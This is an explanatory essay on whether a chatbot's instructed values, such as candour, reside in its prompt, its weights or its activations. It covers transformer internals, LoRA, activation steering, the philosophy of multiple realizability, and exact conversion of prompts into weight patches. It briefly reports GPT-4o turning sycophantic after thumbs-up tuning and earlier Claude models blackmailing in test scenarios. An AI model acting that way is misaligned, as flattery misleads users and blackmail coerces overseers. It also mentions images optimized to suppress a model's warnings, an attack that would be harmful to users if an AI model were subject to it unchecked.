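# Where a language model's instructed values reside when prompts, inputs and weights can substitute for one another

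## How instructions become part of a language model's behaviour

In May 2025, an unauthorized edit to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok made it talk about "white genocide" for a few hours (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). Late that year, a researcher got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values. The model could do this without the document in its prompt because Anthropic had trained it on the text (Willison, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026).

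A company can set a chatbot's behaviour by writing instructions that the model processes at the start of every conversation, or by training the model until it behaves as intended without them. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute its replies. There are also several less familiar methods, and the replies can look the same whichever method is used.

### Tokens, weights and activations

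A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The program picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text until it produces a token that marks the end. Everything before the next token is the model's context, which includes the developer's text, the conversation so far and the part of the reply already written.

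A language model's calculation involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The largest models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Activations are the intermediate results that the model computes from a particular input, so they vary with the input.

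The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (an ordered list) of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Through training, tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings. The model also needs information about each token's position in the sequence, because the later steps do not otherwise account for word order.

### One token's passage through a layer

For example, a chatbot's developer might place the instruction "tell users plainly when their plan has a flaw" before the conversation. A user then writes that he is going to put his savings into lottery tickets. If we leave aside the formatting tokens that real chat systems insert, the last token of his message is "tickets", and the model computes the first word of its reply from the vector at that position.

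That vector passes through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to more than a hundred in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the now standard description of the journey. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. The stream itself does no processing. Whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues analysed toy models of at most two layers, but the description carries over to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In their survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a full layer in two steps, omitting a rescaling operation:

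$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h$ stands for the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens.

The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of "tickets" with the key of every token up to that point, including "plainly" and "flaw" in the developer's instruction. The better a key matches, the larger the share of that token's value that flows into the vector for "tickets". For position $t$ the addition is

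$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, W_V h_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the match scores into positive shares that sum to one. The four matrices $W$ are weights. The shares $a_{t,s}$ are activations, computed afresh for each input. A layer runs many such attention heads side by side and adds up their outputs.

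The second step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward part), processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (in the original design, negative numbers become zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. By Barolo's count, MLPs contain about two-thirds of a model's weights. According to Barez and colleagues, they do much of the transforming of information and retrieving of facts, while attention routes information.

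After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector for "tickets" into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. If the instruction has worked, words that begin a warning are more probable than they would have been without it.

An instruction in the prompt affects later tokens only through attention, because nothing else carries information between positions. The instruction's tokens supply keys and values, which attention uses to update the vectors of later tokens. Retraining instead changes the model's weight matrices. The reply depends on both the vectors and the matrices, so changing one can sometimes have the same effect as changing the other.

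### The stages at which developers set conduct

Nearly all of a model's weights get their values in pretraining. The model processes trillions of tokens of text and predicts each next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, class this as self-supervised learning because the text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given the instruction about flawed plans, a base model might write a second instruction, as if completing a staff handbook.

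In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on example conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations written by people, and newer systems often use millions. System prompts work largely because of this stage, so even the simplest use of a prompt depends on earlier changes to the weights.

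Anthropic also uses synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining material instead of dialogue. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The documents taught the constitution's contents better than the same material rewritten as chat. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model is already used to learning facts from documents after pretraining, while chat examples mostly teach it how to use those facts.

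In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. When the scores come from human judgement, people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The developer doesn't have to write the ideal answer but does have to trust that the score measures what they want.

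Any of these kinds of further training can adjust every weight, or only a few. The best-known economical method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. They freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ and train a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the incoming vector to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is called the rank, and $B$ expands those back to full length. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a single attention matrix of 12,288 rows and columns holds about 151 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 4 together hold 98,304. Because Hu and colleagues also left most matrices unchanged, the file stored for each adapted version of GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the developer can keep the correction as a separate file or add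 it into $W_0$. Once merged, the correction is no longer separate from the original numbers in the matrix, though anyone who kept a copy of $BA$ can subtract it.

Thinking Machines found that LoRA, which trains such a small correction, matched full fine-tuning on datasets of the size typical for this stage but fell behind on very large ones. In reinforcement learning it kept up even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information reinforcement learning supplies. If each graded attempt yields about one bit, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, whereas a rank-1 correction to a model with eight billion weights has about three million adjustable numbers. The experiments rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems rather than candour, but they suggest that a thorough change in behaviour can fit into a very small change in weights.

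Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally well, they can produce different weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) broke fine-tuned weight matrices into their component directions, ordered by strength, and found that the two methods produce very different structures.

The system prompt comes last and changes no weights. The developer, or an operator who builds a product on someone else's model, places this text before the conversation. Deleting it removes its influence from the next conversation. It is also short compared with what training can absorb. Claude's constitution runs to over 35,000 tokens, which by Willison's comparison is more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5.

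Many current models accept pictures as well as text. In the usual design of these vision-language models, a separate network cuts the picture into patches and converts each patch into a vector of the same length as a token's embedding. These vectors join the sequence, and the model attends to them as it does to words, so a picture can alter a reply in the same way as a system prompt. Unlike words, pixels can change by tiny amounts. A patch of sky can be made one per cent brighter, for example. A developer can therefore adjust an image gradually with the same algorithms that adjust weights.

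### Values that someone chose and values that nobody chose

An instructed value is a standing priority or rule of conduct that a developer or operator deliberately gives a model. The term excludes requests that apply to only one answer, such as a user asking for a shorter summary, and the many things a model picks up by accident.

In a 2026 lecture, *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert recalls that OpenAI tuned its model GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 to produce answers that users liked. The model also began to flatter everyone and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI's tests had not caught the change, and the company withdrew the update within days.

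Pretraining can also shape a model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues examined why earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios. They concluded that where safety training had gaps, the model fell back on expectations about AIs from its pretraining text, most likely from science fiction. In one of the tests, misconduct was more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that training on text about AIs changes a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, since the new stories could help whatever the cause.

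The distinction concerns where a value came from, not where it is now stored. Training on candid answers and training on thumbs-up ratings adjust the same matrices, and the weights carry no record of which training changed them. Giving a model a value also does not guarantee that the model will act on it. Anthropic acknowledges this in the January 2026 post that introduced the constitution, and says that one reason for publishing the document is to let outsiders tell intended behaviour from unintended.

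### Five ways to install candour

The instruction about flawed plans is an instructed value of an ordinary kind. Anthropic's post wants something close to it, a model that will "speak frankly" to its users, and the instruction has a natural opponent in the flattery that human ratings tend to reward. A developer could install it by any of five routes:

- For a text prompt, the developer writes "tell users plainly when their plan has a flaw" into the system prompt.
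- For a soft prompt, the developer feeds the model a handful of vectors in place of word embeddings and trains those vectors, with the weights frozen, until the replies are candid.
- For an optimized image, the developer adjusts the pixels of a picture until a vision-language model with that picture in its context points out flaws.
- For activation steering, the developer records activations during candid and evasive replies, subtracts the average of the second group from the average of the first, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model runs.
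- For a weight change, the developer fine-tunes the model on candid answers or on documents that describe a candid assistant, rewards candour in reinforcement learning, or edits a few chosen weights directly.

The text prompt, the soft prompt and the image work through the context, and the model returns to its earlier behaviour when they are removed. Steering changes the model's intermediate calculations without changing the context or the weights. A weight change works even when the context is empty. Lambert ranks prompting, steering and training in increasing order of both effect and effort, so practitioners do not regard them as freely interchangeable.

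Suppose five versions of the chatbot, one for each route, give the man with the lottery tickets an identical warning. Where is the candour in each version? In the version with the system prompt, it comes partly from a sentence that anyone can read and delete. But the same sentence would do little in a base model, so some of what makes the reply candid must lie in the weights that respond to it. In the fine-tuned version, the candour comes from a small difference spread over large matrices. The steered version uses a single direction in the residual stream, but Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a finding. In their example, a direction that turns refusals on and off need not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

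Anyone who wants the candour to last needs the answer, because it determines what to guard: the system prompt file, the weights, the machinery that can alter activations at run time, the images users can upload, or several of these. The answer also depends on how alike the five versions are. Chatbots that agree about lottery tickets may disagree about a business plan, or respond differently once the user objects.

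## When two ways of installing a behaviour count as equivalent

A developer who sees five differently built chatbots give the same warning about lottery tickets might conclude that their candour does not reside anywhere in particular. The reasoning would run as follows:

1. Any route can install the same behaviour.
2. So the value behind the behaviour does not depend on any particular route.
3. Something that does not depend on any particular route has no location.
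4. Nobody can protect something that has no location by guarding a place.

If this is right, a company does not protect its chatbot's values by locking the system prompt file and restricting access to the weights. That conclusion depends heavily on what "the same behaviour" means, which can be anything from one matching reply to identical internal workings.

### Grades of sameness

Two chatbots can match in at least six respects:

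| The chatbots match | What this means for candour |
|---|---|
| on one input | Both give the lottery player the same warning. |
| on a distribution of inputs | Across a large sample of ordinary conversations, both point out flaws equally often. |
| on unfamiliar inputs | They also match on kinds of plan that played no part in installing the candour, such as a climbing route or a mathematical proof. |
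| under pressure | They match when the user objects, pleads or tries to talk the chatbot out of its rule. |
| after further training | They still match after a developer fine-tunes both for some other purpose. |
| in internal computation | They arrive at the warning through the same intermediate steps. |

Two models are behaviourally equivalent if their output probabilities agree over a stated set of inputs. The definition uses probabilities because two quite different models can produce the same warning by chance. The top four rows of the table differ only in which inputs the developer includes in that set.

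Two models can respond identically to every possible input and still change differently under the same further training. Suppose one toy model multiplies its input by a single weight, equal to 1, and another multiplies it by two weights in turn, both equal to 1. Both return every input unchanged. If a training step lowers the first model's weight to 0.9, the same step lowers each of the second model's weights to 0.9, so the second model now multiplies its input by 0.81. Similarly, two equally candid chatbots may differ in candour after an operator fine-tunes them to sell holidays.

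Two programs can produce the same output through different internal computations. To sum the numbers from 1 to 100, one program can add them one by one, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. This matters to a developer who wants to monitor or steer the calculation, because a tool built for one program may be useless on the other.

### Measuring how far two models differ

Researchers often measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities that two models give to a reply $y$, then

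$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The surprise of a reply is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. The KL divergence is the average extra surprise, in units called nats, for an observer who expects $Q$ when the replies come from $P$. It is zero when the models agree exactly and has no upper limit, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes it.

Total variation distance is easier to interpret:

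$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)| = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

Here $A$ can be any set of replies, such as all those that point out the flaw in a plan. If the total variation is 0.1, the two models' probabilities of giving a reply in $A$ differ by at most ten percentage points, whichever set we choose.

Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

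The bound also holds for averages over many inputs, because the average of several square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. An average KL divergence of 0.02 nats therefore allows an average probability shift of up to $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. Actual shifts can come very close to that limit. If one chatbot warns a user 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, the shift is 0.1 and the divergence is about 0.0201 nats.

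It also matters whether the 0.02 nats refers to a whole reply or to one token, since the divergences of successive tokens add up. At 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token reply accumulates 2 nats. Pinsker's upper limit on the total variation distance is then 1, which is uninformative because that distance can never exceed 1.

A large total variation distance between two chatbots' replies need not mean that they differ in candour. If both always give the warning but never in the same words, the distance is 1. To compare their candour, a developer first has to sort the replies into candid and evasive ones.

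Suppose now that two chatbots agree exactly except on one input in a thousand. In that rare case the user has already resigned from his job to pursue a bad plan and asks only for encouragement. The first chatbot points out the flaw with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.2. The average gap is

$$0.999 \times 0 + 0.001 \times |0.9 - 0.2| = 0.0007$$

If we sort replies into candid and evasive, the KL divergence on the rare input is about 1.15 nats. Averaged over all inputs, it is 0.0011 nats, roughly a seventeenth of the 0.02 nats above. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen conversations has a 37% chance of never including the rare input.

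The chatbots are practically interchangeable by these averages, but if each handled a million conversations a day, the second would leave about 700 more people a day without the warning. These people may also be the ones who need it most. A user who wants approval can rephrase his question until he gets it, which makes the rare input more common. The largest gap on any single input, 0.7, would reveal the problem, but developers can measure it only if they know which inputs to try.

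### Turning a prompt into part of the program

The claim that any route will do has some support from the theory of computation, at least when the developer starts from a prompt. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the s-m-n theorem, a basic result about programs with several inputs. For a program with two inputs, $p$ and $x$, it guarantees a mechanical procedure $s$ that fixes $p$ and produces a new program that needs only $x$:

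$$\varphi_{s(e,p)}(x) = \varphi_e(p,x)$$

The letter $e$ stands for the original program's code, and $\varphi_e$ for the function it computes. If the original program raises $x$ to the power $p$, fixing $p$ at 3 gives a program that computes $x \cdot x \cdot x$.

Partial evaluation applies the same idea in practice. Given a program and one fixed input, a partial evaluator does in advance every calculation that depends only on that input and leaves a "residual program" to do the rest. In the 1970s Yoshihiko Futamura applied this to interpreters, which are programs that take another program as input and run it. Fixing that input gives a version of the interpreter that runs only that program.

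In a chatbot with a system prompt, the model acts like an interpreter, with the instruction about flawed plans as its fixed input and the conversation as the input still to come. Operators already use a simple form of partial evaluation when they compute the system prompt's attention keys and values once and reuse them in every conversation. We should therefore expect some program to behave like the prompted chatbot without receiving the prompt as an input. The same is true of a payroll program and its tax rate, so we learn nothing special about values from this equivalence.

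The theorem also guarantees only that a new program exists, not that changing the network's weights can replace the prompt. The simplest such program stores the instruction and adds it to the start of every conversation, so the instruction can still be read and deleted as easily as before. Whether the same network, with the same number of weights, can reproduce the prompt's effect depends on the network's design.

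The reverse is not guaranteed, because a retrained model may behave in a way that no prompt can produce in the original model. For example, if a program takes $p$ and $x$ but ignores $p$ and returns $x$, no choice of $p$ will make it return $x + 1$. Universal interpreters are an exception because they can run any program given to them as input, but a trained language model with a limited context is not guaranteed to be one. What prompts can express must therefore be found largely by experiment. Candour is probably easy to prompt for because a single sentence describes it.

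### Multiple realizability

The step from the behaviour to the value behind it resembles an older argument in the philosophy of mind. Multiple realizability is the thesis that one mental kind, such as pain, can occur in physically different systems. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam used it against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. If that theory were true, every creature that feels pain, including mammals and octopuses, would have to be capable of the same brain state, and no other creature could be. Putnam thought this very unlikely. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its probable transitions to other states and its links with sensory inputs and behaviour, whatever the organism is made of.

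No single sentence, picture or weight correction is present in all five candid chatbots, so candour cannot be identical with any of these. The second step of the argument is sound to that extent, but it also assumes that the same behaviour has the same value behind it. Putnam more carefully held that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organization, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. One chatbot may warn the lottery player because it has calculated that he will probably lose his money. Another may warn him because training made it object whenever savings come up, and it would object to a sensible pension plan too, while the first would not.

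The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a more general difficulty that Lawrence Shapiro raised in 2000. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one remove the cork through the same properties, so they are not two realizations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense. But if two devices work differently, few generalizations hold for both, and those are dull, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

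The dilemma also applies to the chatbots. If the system prompt and the fine-tuning trigger the same computation, both methods produce the same realization of candour, and there is a definite place to look for it. If they trigger different computations, a test of one chatbot may reveal little about the other. Colin Klein made a similar point in 2008 when he argued that discoveries about brittle steel mostly do not apply to brittle glass.

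Shapiro's dilemma leaves out a case. Ken Aizawa replied that differences can compensate for one another, so different parts can produce exactly the same property. In a neural network, for example, one layer could write a signal into the residual stream at double strength and a later layer could read it at half strength, and the output would not change.

In a 1999 paper, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that philosophers tend to describe mental states in broad terms and brain states in fine detail, which makes multiple realization look more common than it is. This objection applies especially to language models. If "candid" means only "usually mentions flaws", and any difference in the weights counts as a different realization, then two training runs that differ only in the order of their examples would count as different realizations of candour.

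The evidence from brains is mixed. When experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, the animals could still see. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics point out that these ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that the rewired tissue had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. So this is not a clear case of different mechanisms performing the same function. Polger and Shapiro (2016) raise similar doubts about multiple realization in the cognitive sciences in a book on the subject. In support of multiple realization, Carrie Figdor cites brain-imaging studies in which the same task activates different areas in different people, or in one person who repeats it.

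To compare the chatbots, we have to look at both how they behave on difficult inputs and what they compute internally. We can't tell from their agreement about lottery tickets whether the five routes produce candour implemented in one way, candour implemented in several ways, or several different values.

### Kinds and instances

Even if candour is multiply realizable, it may still have a location, just as a traveller who could stay at any of five hotels still spends the night at one of them.

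In *Special Sciences*, the best-known defence of multiple realizability, Fodor (1974) observed that some payments involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some signing a cheque. He argued that no useful physical description covers monetary exchange as a kind, and that economics therefore does not reduce to physics. He still accepted that each payment is a physical event, and a physical event happens at some place and time.

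Philosophers call the general distinction type and token. Liebesman recounts in *Types and Tokens* that C. S. Peirce introduced it in 1906 by observing that a printed page contains about twenty instances of "the", although English has only one word "the". Each instance has a place on the page, but Peirce thought the word itself cannot lie on a page at all. Similarly, a developer can store the instruction about flawed plans on paper or on a disk, and each copy is in a definite place even though the text could be stored elsewhere.

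Some philosophers would give the type a location too. Ben Caplan and Carl Matheson take a musical work to be the sum of its performances, so the work is located wherever its performances are. Their opponents hold that the work is abstract and has no location, but both sides can agree about where a given performance took place.

All five chatbots may share candour, as a kind of value, with each other and with a frank human adviser. That kind is not located on any server. The candour of one particular chatbot is an instance of the kind, and it depends on particular files, numbers and machines. "The candour is in the prompt" and "the candour is in the weights" can both be true, as long as they are about different chatbots. David Lewis made this point about pain, using a lottery as an example. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" seem to contradict each other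 until one adds "this week" and "last week".

The comparison with copies of a text has limits, because a copy counts as an instance of a word partly through its surroundings. Liebesman gives the example of the letters "car", which form an English word in an English sentence and a French word meaning "because" in a French one. Likewise, the system prompt would do little in a base model, so the prompted chatbot's candour depends on both the prompt and the weights. An instance can therefore have a location without being compact or easy to remove. Whether the value belongs to the weights, the persona or the whole system is a further question.

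### Which places a developer would have to guard

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that pain may have different physical bases in humans and reptiles, but argued that each mental state has a definite base within one type of structure. He reasoned from engineering that a designer who wants to control both when a state occurs and when it does not must know a physical condition that is necessary and sufficient for the state in that system. A developer who knows only that a certain prompt produces candour in a model does not know what else could sustain the candour or stop it.

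Kim also drew the more radical conclusion that multiply realized mental kinds are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". *Emergence Unscathed* disputes this, but the engineering point does not depend on which view is right.

Kim also allowed for alternative mechanisms within a single system, where the base is "this or that". A chatbot with both a system prompt and fine-tuning for candour may be an example. If either alone is enough to make it candid, deleting the prompt does not remove the candour, and an attacker would have to disable both to remove it.

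Sober (1999) argues in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* that one of the argument's premises contains a reductionist thesis, because calling a property multiply realized assumes that the lower-level facts in each case determine it. A chatbot's weights, context and any run-time steering together fix the probabilities of its replies, apart from small rounding differences, so its candour in a given conversation cannot change unless at least one of them does. People can lock, monitor or back up all of these, so the lack of a single location for candour in general does not prevent a company from protecting the candour of its own chatbot.

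The fourth step is partly right, because guarding one place may not be enough. If candour can be installed by several routes, flattery may be too, including by routes the developer did not use. For example, a user could upload an image optimized to suppress warnings without changing the system prompt file or the weights.

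## Rewriting a prompt as an exact change to the weights

Kleene's theorem left open whether the same network, with different weights, could behave like the chatbot with the instruction about flawed plans. In a transformer, changing the weights can reproduce the instruction's effect exactly, but each change works for only one token. Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved this for the original transformer design in *Learning without training* (2025). Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues extended the proof to the designs of current models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2026).

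### The patch for one token

We return to "tickets", the last token of the lottery player's message. The vector $z$ enters the MLP at that position when the instruction is absent, and $z_C$ enters when it is present. We ignore rescaling for now.

With the instruction, the MLP's first matrix $W$ produces $Wz_C$. To get the same result without the instruction, we need a correction $\Delta W$ such that

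$$(W+\Delta W)\,z = W z_C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta W\, z = W(z_C - z)$$

As long as $z$ is not zero, one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)\,z^{\top}}{|z|^2}$$

Here $z^{\top}$ is $z$ written as a row, and $|z|^2$ is its squared length. When the patch multiplies $z$, the product $z^{\top}z$ equals $|z|^2$ and cancels the denominator, leaving $W(z_C - z)$ as required. The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers as before, so its output is the same. The patch has rank 1 in LoRA's sense, and the single number it extracts from an incoming vector is that vector's overlap with $z$.

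A layer with two-entry vectors is small enough to check by hand:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad z_C=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

With the instruction, the layer computes $Wz_C=(3,3)$. Without it, the result is $(2,0)$. The instruction has added $(0,1)$ to the input, which $W$ turns into $(1,3)$, so the patch is

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

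The patched matrix turns $z$ into $(3,3)$, the same result as with the instruction.

Both matrices map the input $(0,1)$, which is orthogonal to $z$ (their overlap is zero), to $(1,3)$, so the patch has no effect on it. Dherin and colleagues prove that this holds for every input orthogonal to $z$. They also prove that no smaller patch would work, where a patch's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

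A small correction disturbs little else, but it also fails to carry the instruction to other tokens. Suppose another token enters the MLP as $(0,1)$, and the instruction would have turned it into $(1,1)$. The original layer with the instruction again gives $(3,3)$, while the patched layer without it gives $(1,3)$. This token needs a patch of its own, which the same formula gives as

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

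### From one matrix to a whole model

The patch corrects the MLP's output, but the residual stream also carries the attention result past the MLP, and that part still lacks the instruction's contribution. In the original transformer design, the MLP ends by adding a fixed vector called a bias, and changing this bias can supply the missing contribution. The full correction is then a matrix and a vector. Dherin and colleagues note that the matrix resembles the rank-one edits researchers use to change a stored fact, and the vector resembles a steering vector.

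Gemma, Google's family of models with downloadable weights, has no such bias and rescales vectors before and after the MLP. We can handle the first rescaling by taking $z$ and $z_C$ to be the rescaled vectors. Gemma's MLP multiplies its input by two matrices instead of one, and the formula above gives a patch for each.

After the second rescaling, Gemma multiplies each entry of the MLP's output by a learned number. These numbers form a scale vector $m$. Let $v$ and $v_C$ be the residual-stream vectors before the MLP, without and with the instruction, and let $f$ be the MLP's rescaled output just before $m$ multiplies it. Goldwaser and colleagues change each entry of $m$ by

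$$\Delta m_i = \frac{v_{C,i}-v_i}{f_i}$$

Multiplying by $f_i$ then adds exactly the missing $v_{C,i}-v_i$. The formula fails if any $f_i$ is zero and can require a large change to the scale when one is close to zero. For example, if the missing amount is 0.5 and $f_i$ is 0.001, the scale has to rise by 500. Llama and Falcon, two other model families, don't need this division, because a change to the MLP's last matrix can add the missing amount instead.

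The argument for a whole model goes layer by layer. The first layer receives the embedding of "tickets", which is the same with or without the instruction. Once patched, this layer produces the output that the original produced with the instruction. The second layer therefore receives the same input as it did with the instruction, and a patch can correct its output in the same way. Repeating this up to the last layer makes the next-token probabilities match those of the original model with the instruction.

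Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, independently derived a similar result for any layer and any position in the text. They confirmed it on five-layer transformers trained to solve regression problems. In their version each position has a different patch, so the patch depends on the token throughout a message, not only at the last word.

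### Tests on Gemma and Falcon

Goldwaser and colleagues tested their patches on text with the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and with Falcon-7B, and on an image with the four-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. One prompt was a request for a single-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot.

The original model answered with the prompt in its context, while the patched model had no context. Before each new token, the experimenters recomputed the patched model's weight changes to incorporate the prompt and all the text generated so far. They then compared the two models' raw scores for every token in the vocabulary, the total variation distance between their next-token probabilities, and their most probable tokens. When the top tokens differed, the experimenters recorded a mismatch and continued from the original model's choice, so that one error would not affect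 later comparisons.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the outputs were almost identical and the top tokens always matched, for images as well as text. Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In that format, Gemma's top tokens matched only 87.5% of the time, because dividing by tiny numbers magnified the rounding errors. A more stable version of the patch puts most of the correction into the MLP's last matrix and leaves a small remainder for the scale vector. This raised the match rate to 100%. Falcon's top tokens always matched in bfloat16 without this change.

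These results show that the algebra holds despite the rounding errors of real models, but they do not let a developer do without the prompt. Computing a patch requires running the original model with the full prompt and recording what each layer produces, and that run already computes the next token's probabilities. A developer who wants a candid chatbot with an empty system prompt needs one patch that works for every token.

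### Looking for one patch that serves every token

In the two-entry example, a single patch can serve both tokens. Each patch ignores the other token's input, so we can add them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a third token enters as $(1,1)$, and the instruction would have turned it into $(1,2)$. The correct output is $(4,6)$, but the layer with the combined patch gives $(6,6)$. A matrix with two columns can produce any chosen outputs for two independent inputs, but those choices determine its output for every other input. Real matrices have thousands of columns, but a chatbot processes far more distinct inputs than that.

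An exact solution exists for a different kind of attention. In standard attention, the softmax makes each token's share depend on the match scores of all the others. Linearized attention replaces the softmax with something simpler. In the simplest case, an instruction whose tokens have keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ contributes the following to a later token with query $q$:

$$\sum_i (q\cdot k_i)\,v_i = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q$$

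The matrix in brackets depends only on the instruction, so a developer can compute it once. In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) add such a matrix to each attention layer and prove that the result is exact for every later input. They also show that the layer's existing weights cannot generally replace this matrix, because they only multiply the conversation's vectors and so contribute nothing when those vectors are zero, whereas the instruction's matrix stays the same.

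Chen and colleagues tested this on a 12-layer model that had to remember which letter had followed certain trigger letters earlier in a sequence. Accuracy was 99.95% with the earlier text in context, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% again after they converted the text into added matrices. These matrices are about 1% of the model's parameters, and removing them restores the original model. Because the matrices are sums over the prompt's keys and values, we could describe them equally well as new weights or as a compressed copy of the prompt.

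For models with softmax attention, the method is only approximate. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, removing a prompt changed the raw scores by 16.56% on average, and converting the prompt into weight changes reduced this difference to 9.17%. In one example, the prompt was a sentence about where Bill Gates was born. The converted model completed "He is the CEO of" with Microsoft, while the original model without the prompt named a cryptocurrency exchange.

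Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, instead combine many token patches into one. They run Gemma 3 on the same examples with and without an instruction and record the attention output $a_i$ without it, together with the difference $\delta_i$ that the instruction makes. The average of these differences gives a reusable vector, much as averaging gives a steering vector. The reusable matrix is the one that comes closest to all the token patches at once:

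$$\Delta = \arg\min_M \sum_i |M a_i - W\delta_i|^2$$

For the three tokens in the example above, this formula gives

$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&4/3\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The patched layer then gets the second entry of every output right but misses the first by two-thirds, so no token gets exactly the output it would have had with the instruction.

Mazzawi and colleagues tested the method on the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. They needed only five or ten examples to compute the patches for arithmetic, translation, detoxification and capital cities. The figures below are percentages. The translation figures measure similarity of meaning, and lower toxicity figures are better.

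| Task | With the prompt | Patched, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three single-digit numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Remaining toxicity of rewritten comments (90.5 before rewriting) | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Match countries with their capitals | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a value in an invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100 | 91 |
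| Same dictionary, questions worded differently from those used to compute the patch | not reported | 42.7 |

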